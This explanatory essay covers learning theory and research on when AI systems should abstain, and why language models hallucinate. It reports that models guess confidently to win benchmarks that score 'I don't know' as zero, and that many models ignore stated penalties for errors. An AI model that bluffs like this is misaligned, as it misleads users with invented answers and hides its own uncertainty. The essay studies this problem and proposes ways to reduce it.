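In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum worked out how many abstentions a learner can avoid if it is allowed a few mistakes. Their learner answers yes/no questions and, unlike a KWIK learner, is told the correct answer after every question. When it is allowed one mistake, it compares the number of remaining hypotheses that predict yes with the number that predict no. If the smaller group has fewer than √|*H*| members, it gives the larger group's answer, and otherwise it abstains.

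Each of these abstentions eliminates at least √|*H*| hypotheses, so there can be at most √|*H*| of them. If the learner makes its one mistake, the truth lies in the smaller group, which has fewer than √|*H*| members. It can then switch to the cautious algorithm and abstain fewer than √|*H*| more times. The total is at most 2√|*H*|. In general, a learner that may make *k* mistakes needs at most

(*k* + 1) |*H*|^(1/(*k* + 1))

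abstentions. For a million hypotheses, the limits are:

| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions needed at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

In the last row, the learner always answers with the majority of the remaining hypotheses. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, and a million can be halved only 19 times before fewer than two are left.

Almost all of the reduction in "I don't know" answers comes from allowing the first few mistakes, so a learner allowed no mistakes may have to say "I don't know" far more often than one allowed a single mistake. But the correct hypothesis must still be among those the learner considers, and the general algorithm has to check all of them, which takes too long when there are very many.

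### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

A learner that misclassifies a parcel can carry on with the next one, but a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent choosing between two untried actions, one of which leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The agent has seen nothing that indicates which is which, so no way of choosing can guarantee a good result.

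Their agent can ask a mentor, who shows what the mentor would do in the same situation. But Plaut, Zhu and Russell had shown in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that, without further assumptions, even an agent with a mentor must either keep asking for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The crucial extra assumption is that experience carries over to similar situations. If the mentor chose an action in one situation, then in a similar situation that action can be worse than the mentor's choice by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the two situations. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped between those sizes, the agent would need a measure of distance that put the two spots far apart.

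At each step, the agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm to choose a default action. It finds the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If that situation is close enough to the current one, the agent acts on its own. Otherwise it asks for help. It also asks at random now and then to keep improving its default choices.

Plaut and colleagues proved that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls towards zero. Because this guarantee is relative to the mentor, an agent with a reckless mentor may be reckless too.

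The share of steps can fall very slowly. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation, the guaranteed limit on the share shrinks in proportion to *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)), where *T* is the total number of steps. Halving the limit takes 16 times as many steps when *n* is 1, and about four million times as many when *n* is 10.

These assumptions rarely hold in practice. The mentor must always be available, the mentor's way of choosing must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and the agent must measure perfectly how similar situations are. Plaut and colleagues compare the last requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

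### What 99 checked examples can guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, gives a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set includes the right one. It requires neither a list of hypotheses nor a mentor.

Suppose a model gives a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question. Someone has checked 99 questions, and the set should miss the right answer at most 10% of the time. The method has three steps:

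1. For each checked question, subtract the probability the model gave to the right answer from 1. A high score means that the model considered the right answer unlikely.
2. Sort the 99 scores and find the 90th smallest. Say it is 0.7.
3. For a new question, keep every option that scores 0.7 or less, which means every option with a probability of at least 30%.

If the model gives one option 95%, only that option remains. If it gives two options 45% and 40%, both remain.

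This works because, if nothing distinguishes the new question from the 99 checked ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the right answer is in the set. Ties can only raise this chance.

The argument requires the 100 questions to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to come in any order. Cards from a well-shuffled pack are exchangeable, for example, even though each card affects which cards can come later. The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated, or even informative. If they are poor, the sets are large but still include the right answer 90% of the time.

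The 90% is an average over possible sets of 99 checked questions as well as over new questions. If the questions are independent draws from the same source, the actual rate for any one set of 99 typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

The guarantee also covers all questions together and may not hold for each kind. Suppose 80% of questions are about common subjects and 20% about rare ones. If the set includes the right answer to every common question but only half of the rare ones, the overall rate is

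0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%.

A user who asks only about rare subjects gets sets that are wrong half the time. The developer can fix this by calculating a separate threshold for rare questions, but that requires at least nine checked examples. With fewer, the only way to guarantee 90% is to keep every option. The developer also has to decide in advance which questions count as rare, just as Roxanne had to choose a class of readings for her fuel gauge.

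A system could use these sets to decide when to abstain, answering only when one option is left. But its answers could be right less than 90% of the time. Suppose that for 50 of 100 questions one option is left, and it is right 40 times. For the other 50, several options are left and always include the right one. The sets then include the right answer for 90 of the 100 questions, as guaranteed, but the system is right on only 40 of the 50 questions it answers, or 80%.

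A developer can make questions exchangeable by shuffling a fixed collection and checking 99 of them. But next month's questions may be different, because the news has changed or a new group has started using the system. A chatbot's free-form answers add another difficulty, because there is no short list of options to keep or discard.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A changing mix of questions would matter less if a program could recognise questions unlike those it was trained and checked on. It could abstain on them, and its past accuracy would still be a guide to the rest. But this may not be possible, because the program would have to learn to recognise unfamiliar questions from familiar ones alone.

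In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when a program can learn to do this. They call detection learnable if, as the training set grows, the program's results approach those of the best detector it could have chosen, at a rate that holds in every situation under consideration.

They proved that this is impossible if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap in any way. Suppose a sensor's familiar readings are spread evenly between 0 and 10. In one world, all unfamiliar readings are between 20 and 30, so the best detector accepts everything up to 10. In another, half of all new readings are unfamiliar and lie between 9 and 10, so the best detector flags that range, though this causes a few false alarms. The training data are the same in both worlds, so a program can't use them to choose the better detector.

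Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Suppose each input is a serial number with a billion possible values, and all unfamiliar inputs share one number that no familiar input has. After the program has seen a million familiar examples, more than 99% of the numbers are still unseen. If it accepts unseen numbers, it may miss every unfamiliar input, but if it flags them, it also flags nearly all familiar inputs. More examples would help with a billion numbers, but for any number of examples, a larger range of numbers would cause the same problem.

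The theorem of Fang and colleagues for this case has three conditions. The available detectors must be able to flag any given input, at least one must accept infinitely many inputs, and the detectors as a group must have finite VC dimension, a limit on flexibility that is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable. For standard neural networks, and for common detectors that flag an input when the network's score is low, they found that detection without overlap is learnable, given a large enough network, if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs with a fixed number of pixels meet this condition, since there are finitely many ways to colour the pixels. But there are so many possible photographs that learnability in principle doesn't mean any realistic training set would be enough.

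*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar results for detectors judged by the area under the ROC curve, so setting the threshold more carefully would not avoid the problem.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result. They showed that detection is still impossible in general, even without overlap, when the number of examples the program needs can vary from one situation to another and the program can use any detector. If half of new inputs are unfamiliar, no program can guarantee an expected error rate below 25% in every situation.

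They also found conditions that make detection possible. The simplest is a gap of known size between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The program can then accept any input that is closer to a training example than the width of the gap, and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it raises fewer false alarms as the training set grows. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, the program can calculate in advance how many examples it needs. Plaut and colleagues' agent follows much the same rule, asking for help in any situation too far from those it has asked about before.

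Whether real inputs have such a gap depends on the task. Fang and colleagues mention a common test with handwritten digits as the familiar images and photographs of textures as the unfamiliar ones, which differ so much that a gap is plausible. In a harder test, both sets are small photographs of everyday objects, but from different categories, and the theory doesn't yet establish when that kind of detection can work. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors often do well in practice because real data and the usual tests happen to have helpful properties or aren't the worst cases that the theorems cover.

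The questions a language model can't answer may look almost the same as those it can. A question about Adam Kalai's birthday differs from one about Einstein's only in the name. The two questions are close if similarity is judged by wording, so a detector would need a measure of distance that reflects how much the model has learned about each person.

### Why true examples are not enough

A developer could check a model's statements instead of the questions it is asked. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked whether a program trained only on true statements can learn to tell whether a model ever produces false ones.

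Their framework has a list of possible worlds, each defined by which statements are true in it. One world is real, but the detector isn't told which. It receives the real world's true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether a given statement is true in a given possible world, and whether the model would produce it. After each statement it receives, the detector must guess whether the model hallucinates, meaning that the model would produce at least one false statement. The detector succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on, even if it can't identify that point.

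In a hypothetical lottery with infinitely many numbered tickets, a model labels every ticket a winner. In one possible world, every ticket does win. In each of the others, only a finite number win, and there is one such world for every finite set of tickets. The detector receives examples of winning tickets but never of losing ones.

Suppose the detector is told only that ticket 1 won, again and again. If ticket 1 is the only winner, the model hallucinates, so a successful detector must eventually output "hallucinates". An opponent can wait for that output and then announce that ticket 2 won too. If the opponent then repeats tickets 1 and 2, the detector must eventually output "hallucinates" again, because those may be the only winners. The opponent can continue this way against any successful detector, with ticket 3, ticket 4 and so on. Every ticket is eventually announced as a winner, so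 the model was right all along, but the detector has wrongly output "hallucinates" infinitely many times.

The lottery is a version of a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold, who asked whether a learner can identify a language from correct sentences alone. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) describes the obstacle as one-sided evidence. The learner sees more and more true examples, but nothing corrects it if its idea of the language is too broad.

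Karbasi and colleagues proved that detecting hallucinations from true examples is possible for exactly those lists of worlds for which Gold's kind of identification is possible. A program that has identified the real world can detect hallucinations by comparing the model's statements with that world. Conversely, a program can use a hallucination detector to identify the real world. It discards any world that lacks a statement it has already seen to be true. It then runs the detector on each remaining world as if that world were a model's output, which eventually exposes the worlds containing statements that are false in the real one. The program picks the first world on its list that passes both tests.

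In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out when identification is possible. Each world must have a finite set of true statements that no smaller world inside it fully contains. The world in which every lottery ticket wins has no such set, because any finite set of winners might be all the winners there are. Few rich collections of worlds meet the condition. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) notes that even the regular languages, the simplest standard family in computer science, do not meet it.

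It is easier to produce true statements than to recognise all the false ones. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that for any list of possible languages, each with infinitely many sentences, a program that sees only correct examples can eventually produce new correct sentences and no incorrect ones. The program can stay within part of the language without working out exactly which sentences belong to it, but it may leave out many correct sentences.

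Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection becomes possible for any list of worlds if the detector also receives false statements, so that every possible statement eventually appears, labelled true or false. The detector checks whether the model would produce any of the statements labelled false, and flags the model once it finds one. This catches every model that hallucinates, because one of its false statements eventually appears with its label, and it never flags a model that doesn't. In the lottery, the announcement of a single losing ticket would be enough.

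Some assumptions of the negative result favour the detector, and relaxing them would not make detection easier. The detector has unlimited time and computing power, every statement is clearly true or false, and none of its examples is mislabelled. But the theorem also requires the detector to succeed in every world on the list, whatever order an opponent chooses for the examples, and to judge everything the model could ever produce. A detector that catches most invented citations or most wrong birthdays therefore does not contradict the theorem.

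The positive result assumes far more labels than anyone has. Developers collect labelled false statements when people rate a model's answers, and Karbasi and colleagues think their theorem supports this practice. But people can label only a tiny share of the statements a model might produce, and they mislabel some. The theorem doesn't specify how many labels are enough, and its detector doesn't generalise from one false statement to similar ones. If a model's only false statement were about one lottery ticket, the detector would miss it until someone labelled that statement.

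## Why language models guess

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a program that sees only true statements can learn to produce new true ones without error if it may leave many true statements out. Pretraining doesn't allow these omissions, because the loss rises whenever a model gives a low probability to something people wrote. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is how guessing starts, and that it persists because developers compare models on tests that reward it.

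### From producing statements to classifying them

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" starts with a task other than generating text, in which a program sorts plausible statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the test statements come from the same source as the training text, which the paper assumes contains no errors. The other half are errors picked at random. "I don't know" counts as valid.

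Any language model can do this task. Write |*V*| for the number of valid statements and |*E*| for the number of possible errors. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

The error rate is the share of the model's generated statements that are errors. The last term, *δ*, is the absolute difference between the share of the model's statements that are above the threshold and the share of the source's statements that are above it.

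The proof deals separately with the classifier's two kinds of mistake:

1. **Errors that it accepts.** Each error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. The model produces an accepted error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice as much.
2. **Valid statements that it rejects.** Twice their share of the test is their share of the source. Apart from *δ*, the model produces statements below the threshold as often as the source contains them. But at most |*V*| of these are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so valid ones account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's output. The rest are errors.

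Suppose the source mentions the birthdays of 100 people equally often. A model has learned 80 of them and gives all 365 dates the same probability for each of the other 20 people. There are 100 valid statements and 36,400 errors. Each learned birthday has a probability of 1/100, far above the threshold of 1/36,400. Each date for the other 20 people has a probability of 1/36,500, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects their true birthdays along with the false ones. Those 20 true statements make up 10% of the test, so the bound is 2 × 10% − 0.3% = 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

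A model could avoid all errors by repeating only the 80 birthdays it has learned. But then all of its output would be above the threshold, compared with 80% of the source, so *δ* would be 20% and the bound would fall just below zero. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) make the same check for a model that always answers "I don't know". That model never errs either, but its *δ* is close to 1.

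Pretraining works against both of these models. Suppose a developer multiplies every probability above the threshold by 1 + *a* and then rescales all of them so that they add up to one. Horokh and Rizzo show that, at *a* = 0, the loss changes at a rate of

(model's share above the threshold) − (source's share above the threshold),

which is *δ* apart from its sign. If this isn't zero, a small adjustment in one direction or the other lowers the loss, so training still has something to gain. The model that only repeats 80 birthdays has an infinite loss, because it gives a probability of zero to birthdays that people do write about.

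### Facts that appear only once

The bound implies few errors where valid statements are easy to recognise, as with spelling, and many where they are hard to recognise, as with birthdays, because no pattern connects a person to a date. Kalai and colleagues represent such arbitrary facts by assuming that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. If the training text never answers a question, training gives the model no information about which answer is right. On average the classifier then does no better than a coin toss on that question, so the model's error rate is at least roughly the share of the source that concerns unanswered questions.

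Alan Turing found a way to estimate the chance that the next example will be new, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The chance is about equal to the share of examples so far that occurred exactly once. This is because an example taken out of the collection will be missing from the rest only if it occurred once. If ten mentions of birthdays include six of Einstein's, two of Marie Curie's and one each of two other people's, the chance that the next mention is of somebody new is about 20%.

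A singleton is a question that the training text answers exactly once, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, *N*. If every question has at least *w* wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

Take 100 million training examples, 20% of them singletons, and 364 wrong dates for each birthday. For a calibrated model, with *δ* = 0, the bound is

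0.2 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 × 18.4)/10,000 = 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 0.18.

So the model errs at least about 18% of the time. This lower bound can't be raised much. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer it sees and guesses the rest, and with these numbers it almost certainly errs no more than 20.1% of the time.

With 5,000 examples, however, the term that contains *N* is about 1.2. The bound is then below zero even if every example is a singleton, so any error rate is consistent with it. At a singleton rate of 20%, it takes about 330,000 examples for the bound to rise above zero. This weakness in the proof is no reason to expect models trained on less text to make fewer errors.

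Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. A calibrated model produces that phrase about a person's birthday as often as the writers of the text do, and someone who writes an obituary usually knows the date. The model's rate of "I don't know" therefore reflects how often the writers lacked the answer, which has little to do with how often the model lacks it.

Rare facts explain only some errors. Models that miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" received the word as the pieces D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. An older kind of model, which predicts each word from only the two before it, can't tell whether a sentence that continues "was completely out of" began with "She lost it" or "He lost it". If it must choose between "her mind" and "his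 mind", it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it has seen.

Language models are notorious for inventing references to books and papers, even though most references should appear many times in the training data because authors publicise their work. Kalai and colleagues suggest this is because neural networks store titles less well than databases do. If so, a low singleton rate does not guarantee few hallucinations.

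### Testing the singleton relation

The relation first appeared in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover questions or abstention. Miao and Kearns tested that version in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They used 10,000 facts about films to train simple models that predict each word from the one before, and varied how often each fact was repeated. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate could stay below the singleton rate because the models also became less calibrated.

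Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower rates again went with fewer hallucinations, but the size of the effect varied so much between models that Miao and Kearns treat the theory as a qualitative guide. The published version lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology, which match the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala.

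The researchers also made models less calibrated on purpose. Near the end of training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times, which cut one model's hallucination rate by about 40% and left its accuracy roughly unchanged. The model had become more likely to produce the facts it had seen repeatedly, much like the model that sticks to 80 birthdays. But in two versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, repetition late in training increased hallucination, and repetition at the start reduced it by only 8% to 10%.

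Frequency barely predicted invented answers in a more practical task. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) had models match medical terms to their codes in SNOMED CT, a large catalogue of medical concepts. The correlation between how common a concept was in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries and how often models invented a code for it was only −0.04. This is a weak test of the theory, since a condition can be common in hospitals while its code is rare in the text a model learned from. But it does show that models can still make things up about familiar subjects.

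The theory's assumptions have drawn criticism too. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 version has no independent notion of truth. A statement counts as a fact only if it belongs to the source of the training text, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" when it produces a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The later version lets the theorist choose which statements count as errors.

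Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object to the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under that assumption, a model would have almost no chance of producing a new truth, but in science some untested ideas are much more plausible than others. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA, and counted a discovery when a proposal exactly matched a result published after the model's training text ended. Models trained on data with more singletons made more discoveries, so going beyond the training text can lead to discoveries as well as errors.

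### What calibration means here

The theorem allows for language models that never hallucinate. In their 2025 version, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The bound covers every language model, including those that search for documents, but a model can avoid errors if its *δ* is large, for example because it says "I don't know" much more often than its training text does. Later training should move models away from the statistics of their training text, so they expect a well-behaved assistant to be poorly calibrated in this sense.

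*δ* is about how often a model writes something, which is different from the confidence it would state in an answer, so the point above is not a recommendation of overconfidence. A model that gives every date a 1-in-365 chance of being Kalai's birthday, and then writes one of them, can have perfectly calibrated text probabilities and still almost always be wrong. If it added that it was 0.3% sure, its stated confidence would also be calibrated, but the user would still have an invented date.

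A model that says "I don't know" about every birthday it hasn't learned is a badly calibrated imitation of obituaries, because obituaries hardly ever contain those words. But the confidence it states in the birthdays it does give can exactly match how often they are correct. The theorem therefore doesn't force developers to choose between accurate confidence and few hallucinations.

The two kinds of calibration coincide in multiple-choice tests, where a model only has to produce the letter of its answer. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on such questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards.

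### Why guessing wins

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests don't reward abstaining. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. The test-taker has a finite list of plausible answers, at least one of which is right, so their probabilities of being right add up to at least one, and at least one answer has a probability above zero. Giving that answer earns more than zero points on average, so "I don't know" is never the best response, however little the test-taker knows. Access to a search engine doesn't change this, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

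A blind guess at a birthday is worth only 1/365 of a point, but guesses at easier questions add up. SimpleQA, a test from OpenAI, has 4,326 short factual questions, such as the years in which Santa Anna was vice president. Kalai and colleagues gave it to two of OpenAI's smaller models:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

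o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors. Deducting just over 0.08 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When both models were instructed to always answer, GPT-5-mini was right 21.8% of the time and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's lead came from guessing more often rather than from greater knowledge.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten tests from four influential leaderboards in June 2025. They included graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, the programming test SWE-bench and the very hard Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair one with some factual errors gets 5 or 6, so inventing an answer may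 still score higher than admitting ignorance.

The survey covers what leaderboards display prominently. One of the four organisations also runs a separate safety leaderboard that includes a test on which "I don't know" is often the right answer. Kalai and colleagues think adding more such tests won't help much as long as the headline scores reward guessing.

### Stating the penalty

They propose changing the existing tests instead, by stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. Some exams for people work this way, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges, and the American SAT used to. The rule can set a penalty for errors or, equivalently, give partial credit for abstaining. That credit equals the threshold in Chow's rule, so a penalty of 3 corresponds to 75% credit.

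To see how scoring affects a developer's choices, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations on SimpleQA. A model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and if not, it abstains. The average scores without and with this check were:

| | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
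|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check makes all four models look worse on the usual measure (first column), so a developer who cared about accuracy would leave it out. When the rule is stated, the check helps in every case.

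The comparison makes open rubrics look slightly better than they are. With a penalty, the check improves the score whether or not the question mentions the penalty, as the second column shows. Stating the rule makes a difference when there is no penalty, but there Kalai and colleagues used a different procedure. The instructions said never to abstain, so the model chose the better of its two answers. The gain in the no-penalty column therefore comes from a second attempt, not from abstaining. The result still supports their practical point that a model that knows the rule can guess in an exam and abstain elsewhere.

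Stating the penalty also helped without the check. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero even though the question stated the rule, so they would have done better by never answering.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Other experiments found that models responded less to penalties. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, 2026) told ten models about penalties for wrong answers, ranging from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, answering improves the expected score only when a model is more than 99% confident, yet the models still answered almost everything, including questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Telling them to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

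Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effects of the stated threshold and the wording in 12 versions of small open models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. A higher threshold should raise abstention or leave it unchanged, but increasing the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

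One version made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions. For example, it declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a stricter one, which no fixed level of confidence could justify. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is weighing the consequences of an error, because it may only be reacting to being offered a phrase for declining.

The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested generally abstained more as the threshold rose, and larger models in Moon's study sometimes made better use of a probability supplied in the prompt. Fuller instructions may also help. *I-CALM* (2026) combined announced payoffs with a request for the model's confidence and guidance about honesty and humility, which reduced the share of false answers among those the models gave.

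These failures show that an open rubric can measure the problem, but that writing one into a prompt won't reliably fix it. They are still consistent with the argument about incentives, since it is unsurprising that many models fail to obey a stated penalty if developers have never rewarded them for doing so.

Another objection is that users rarely state a penalty. Whether they ask what an acronym stands for or how many people a lift can hold, they expect the chatbot to work out how much an error matters. A model could learn to abstain perfectly when a question states the penalty and still guess in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests with unstated penalties are closer to real use and could measure whether a model judges the stakes correctly, if people could agree on the right penalty for each question. A partial answer is for the company running a chatbot to state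 a threshold once, in the instructions the model receives before every conversation. This would suit a pharmacy's chatbot better than a general assistant, whose users ask about many subjects.

### How much scoring explains

The survey of leaderboards establishes that developers have an incentive to build models that guess, but it doesn't measure how strongly they respond to that incentive. They can evidently resist it, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA by the usual measure. A stronger test would be to train the same model under two scoring rules and leave everything else unchanged.

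*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects this explanation. It argues that hallucination results from the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, and that incentives affect only how it appears on the surface. On this view, fixing it requires adding a separate component that checks claims. The program with a database and a calculator doesn't refute this, since it isn't a transformer. The SimpleQA comparison is a stronger objection. GPT-5-mini answered 20.8% of the questions wrong and o4-mini 76.8%, which for a user is much more than a surface difference. The transformer may make it impossible to eliminate hallucinations without outside checks, but training still determines how many there are.

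Scoring can explain wrong answers only when a model has some sign that it may be wrong. A model that is 95% confident in a common misconception should state it even with a penalty of 3, and the errors that models repeat in every sample are often of this kind. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that such false confidence matters a great deal. They applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models, but they all still scored lower than a model that never answers. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91%, with a calibration error of 84 percentage points.

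## What language models register about their own knowledge

Penalising errors more heavily on a test won't help a model choose the right questions to abstain on unless something inside it differs between the questions it can answer and those it can't. Even when the model's stated confidence is a poor guide to which questions it can answer, its internal activity may contain better information that it doesn't express in its output.

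A model has knowledge of its own knowledge, in a sense that researchers can test, if it has an internal state that meets three conditions:

1. **The state varies with whether the model can answer.** To test this, researchers train a small classifier to predict from the state whether the model will be right, and try it on new questions.
2. **The state affects what the model does.** Researchers change the state artificially, leave the question alone, and see whether the model abstains more or less often.
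3. **The state carries more than the evident difficulty of the question.** Anyone can guess that a model will do better on Einstein's birthday than on Adam Kalai's. The test is whether a model predicts its own success better than another model can.

### How a probe works

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned large language models to predict, from a question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) summarise the results in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. The predictions were accurate on the kinds of questions used in training and still useful on other kinds, where larger models did better. The predicted probabilities also tended to rise when the prompt included a relevant hint, as they should if they reflected whether the model could answer.

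But fine-tuning changes a model, so its predictions may reflect what it learned in that training and not what it registered before. A probe leaves the model unchanged. As a language model processes text, each of its layers (successive stages of calculation) produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. In Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers usually build a probe in three steps:

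1. Ask the model several thousand questions, save the hidden state at the end of each question, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Give each number *h* in the hidden state a weight *w*, and calculate a score *s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*, where *b* is a constant. Adjust the weights until 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)) is as close as possible to 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.
3. Fix the weights and measure the area under the ROC curve on questions the probe has not seen.

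A score of 2 means an 88% chance that the model will be right, and a score of −2 means 12%. The new questions in step 3 are essential because a probe with 4,096 weights can fit a few thousand answers largely by luck. A probe that passes this test shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

### Labelling one model's ignorance with another

Ahdritz and colleagues used probes to identify which of a model's uncertainties could go away if the model knew more. A model may be unsure how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in" because it doesn't know that Vänern is in Sweden. It may be just as unsure how to continue "Vänern is", but only because many continuations are possible.

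To tell such cases apart, the researchers ran a larger model on the same text. They labelled the small model's uncertainty as epistemic where the larger model was almost certain. They then trained a probe to predict this label from the small model's hidden states alone.

The two models tend to be unsure in the same places, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting the small model's uncertainty. To prevent this, the researchers compared only words on which the small model was about equally unsure. They also balanced the preceding words, since almost any model is unsure what follows a full stop.

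With versions of LLaMA that had 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, the probe had an area of 0.94 on new Wikipedia articles, compared with 0.54 for the best rule based on the small model's uncertainty alone. The same probe, without further training, had an area of 0.88 on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, 0.82 on computer code and 0.79 on proceedings of the European Parliament.

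This task was easier than it would be in practice, because Ahdritz and colleagues left out words on which the larger model was only moderately confident and kept the two classes equal in size. They concede that the probes still miss too many cases on realistic text. The labels also reflect the larger model's confidence, and it may be confident in a misconception.

A second method needs no larger model and resembles training on pairs of expert answers. The small model first sees a completed sentence, such as "Vänern is the largest lake in Sweden", and then the same sentence unfinished. If it lacked the fact, it should now copy "Sweden". After "Sweden has beautiful landscapes", it should be less likely to copy the ending, because "Sweden has beautiful" can end in other ways. This method had an area under the curve of about 0.70 on LLaMA, compared with about 0.55 for simpler measures. It failed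 on another family of models, Pythia, which tended to repeat whatever they had just seen.

### Familiar names

Some internal states respond to whether a model recognises a name. *Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models* (Ferrando et al., 2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks hidden states into simpler patterns. Many of these patterns respond to one recognisable thing. Some indicated whether the model could recall facts about an athlete or a film, and by changing these, the researchers could make the model refuse to answer questions about people and films it knew.

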